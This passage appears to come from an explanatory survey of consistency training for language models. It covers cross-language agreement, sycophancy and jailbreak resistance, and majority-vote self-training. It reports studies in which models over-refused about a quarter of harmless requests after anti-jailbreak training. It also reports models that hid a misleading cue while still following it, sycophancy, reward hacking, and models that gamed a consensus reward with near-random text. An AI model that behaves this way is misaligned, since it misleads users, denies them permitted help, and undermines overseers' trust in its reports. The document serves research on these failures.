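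Reasoning models may also revise their answers less often than their long outputs suggest. *First Try Matters*, a 2025 analysis of eight such models on mathematics problems, found that reflection after the first complete answer mostly confirmed it. Similarly, Althoubi found that reasoning made wrong answers rarer but more alike. Current models can therefore catch many of their own slips, but rechecking is less effective against errors they learned in training. It works better when the model can check its answer against evidence, as when Claude Opus 4.8 checked its work on professional tasks against the source files and revised it.

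### Training for agreement across languages

Resck and colleagues trained models to give the same answer in eight languages. Their questions concern everyday culture, where the right answer may depend on who is asking. A model told that the user is British might name Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. The training has four steps:

1. The model answers each multiple-choice question in all eight languages.
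2. The option that most languages chose becomes the target, provided that at least two chose it and there is no tie.
3. In each language, the program pairs the target with a rejected answer. This is the model's own answer if it differed from the target, and otherwise usually a random other option.
4. Direct preference optimization, a standard training method, makes the target more likely relative to the rejected answer. Each batch contains all eight versions of a question.

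The training doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers. The first two columns below show a version of kappa adapted to eight languages, before and after training. The other columns show how often the model followed the user's stated nationality when prompted to, and its accuracy on cultural questions about the eight countries in the training data.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open answers | Followed nationality | Cultural knowledge |
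|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

The training used only multiple-choice questions, so its effect transferred to open answers, although the gain there was small in absolute terms. Consistency rose in 29 of 30 comparisons across models, language groups and prompts, 12 of them statistically significant. The scores for open answers are probably too low, because the program matched answers against word lists and counted equivalent wording missing from those lists as disagreement.

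Llama became more consistent but less knowledgeable. A softer rule for choosing the target recovered most of the loss. It added up each option's probabilities across languages, gave more weight to languages in which the model was confident, and skipped questions where the top two options were close. With this rule, Llama followed the stated nationality 48.2% of the time and scored 67.9% on cultural knowledge, with no significant change in consistency. This version is the better first choice for training on a consensus when the model is uncertain about many of the targets.

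### Training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, treats both problems as failures of consistency, in which the answer changes because of parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect it. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. A jailbreak is text wrapped around a harmful request to make a model comply.

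They took a clean prompt, let the model answer it, and then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contained the opinion or the jailbreak. Chua and colleagues had introduced this method, bias-augmented consistency training, in 2024. A second version trained the model's internal activations on the end of the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean one. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows:

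| Measure | Before | Training on outputs | Training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Jailbreaks that worked (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answered harmless but suspicious-looking prompts (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on outputs nearly eliminated jailbreaks in one test set, but the model then refused about a quarter of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. The gain against sycophancy was small for Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions, and larger for Gemma 3 27B, whose score rose from 67.8% to about 80% with either method.

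Training on the model's own fresh answers also helped. Gemini's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on old answers from GPT-3.5, but only to 89.1% after training on its own outputs.

The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts where the model had refused the clean version. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. They fine-tuned specific faults into models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. Training models to match their activations reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) by an average of 55 points, but it increased sycophancy by 19 points. The models were already sycophantic, so the answers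 they learned to repeat often contained the fault. With the methods that train on a model's selected or revised answers, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs. The effect nearly vanished in one comparison of models that had already been through ordinary safety and instruction training, so the danger is greatest when consistency training comes before that training.

Training on whole responses can also teach a model to stop mentioning the user's opinion while still following it, because the clean answer never mentions that opinion. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that after ordinary consistency training, two open-weight models were much less likely to mention a misleading cue when it had changed their answer.

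Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model picks the suggested option. If p is that rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it, each response with the cue earns

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.4 and p₀ = 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns 0.14, whatever the explanation says. On kinds of cue that weren't in the training data, this reduced cue-following as much as the older method in one model and more in the other, and the models went on mentioning the cues. It needed only 64 training questions instead of about 2,000, but 256 samples for each.

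### When a model trains on its own majority

The main risk of rewarding agreement between samples is that a model can get the reward without being right. If it answers "March" to every question about dates, or "I don't know" to every question, its samples agree perfectly.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems using its own majority answers. They drew 32 answers per problem, gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the majority, updated the model and repeated. At its peak, average accuracy on three separate competition tests was about double the starting level. With two of the three training sets, this peak was as high as the one reached by training on the correct answers.

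With DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at around 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment because the model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets also caused a collapse.

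Other experiments suggest that this instability is common. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the only tested model that stayed stable under prolonged training with majority rewards was one specialized in mathematics. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

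That proof makes the early gains puzzling, since the majority answer is one the model already favoured. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain the gains in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches. Each update sums the changes from hundreds of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. If 100 wrong labels each push the model one unit in unrelated directions, the pushes mostly cancel and total about 10 units, whereas 100 pushes in a shared direction total 100. In five models, the errors in the majority labels were about as unrelated as random noise, and the expected update pointed in the same direction as one based on correct answers.

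The pattern of the reward errors mattered more than their number. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct rewards left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share according to response length ruined it. Majority rewards should therefore fail where a model's mistakes share a pattern, as with widespread misconceptions. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when training repeats the same problems often enough for errors to accumulate. Even in their successful runs, training on correct answers produced better final results than training on majority rewards.

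Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on all the test sets, so a small graded sample was enough to show when to stop. They used 1% of the training problems.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model once and never updated them. This kept training stable with similar accuracy, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels.
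- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided the collapse for three full passes. Picking the problems with the largest majorities worked, so this needs no correct answers.

*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) also starts with easy problems when training weak models, and it gives no reward when the samples have no majority. Fixed labels are the simplest precaution, but they still preserve the original model's consistent errors, so a graded sample is necessary even then.

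### Testing a repair

Because silence and repetition both score perfectly on consistency, a tester has to measure accuracy, consistency and useful detail on the same questions, before and after the repair. For long answers, this means counting the true and false claims in each answer and the agreement between runs. These invented figures show why all three are needed:

| System | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Agreement |
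|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stores its first answer and repeats it | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Removes weakly supported claims | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Corrects claims from documents | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The last row improves on the original in every column. Removing claims gets rid of 2.5 false ones but also 2 true ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 2/2.5 = 0.8 times as much harm as a true one does good. Chain-of-Verification removed 3.8 false facts per biography but lost about 0.5 true ones, so by the same calculation it was worthwhile if a false fact did more than 0.13 times as much harm as a true one did good.

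The tester should use questions that weren't used in the repair and include tasks the repair wasn't meant to affect, since problems like Llama's loss of cultural knowledge and Gemini's refusals of harmless requests would show up there. If the model is still training, the tester should repeat the test at regular intervals, because a model that passes early can still collapse later.

The tester should also measure agreement separately for right and wrong answers. A repair that raises agreement only among wrong answers improves the overall consistency score but makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right.
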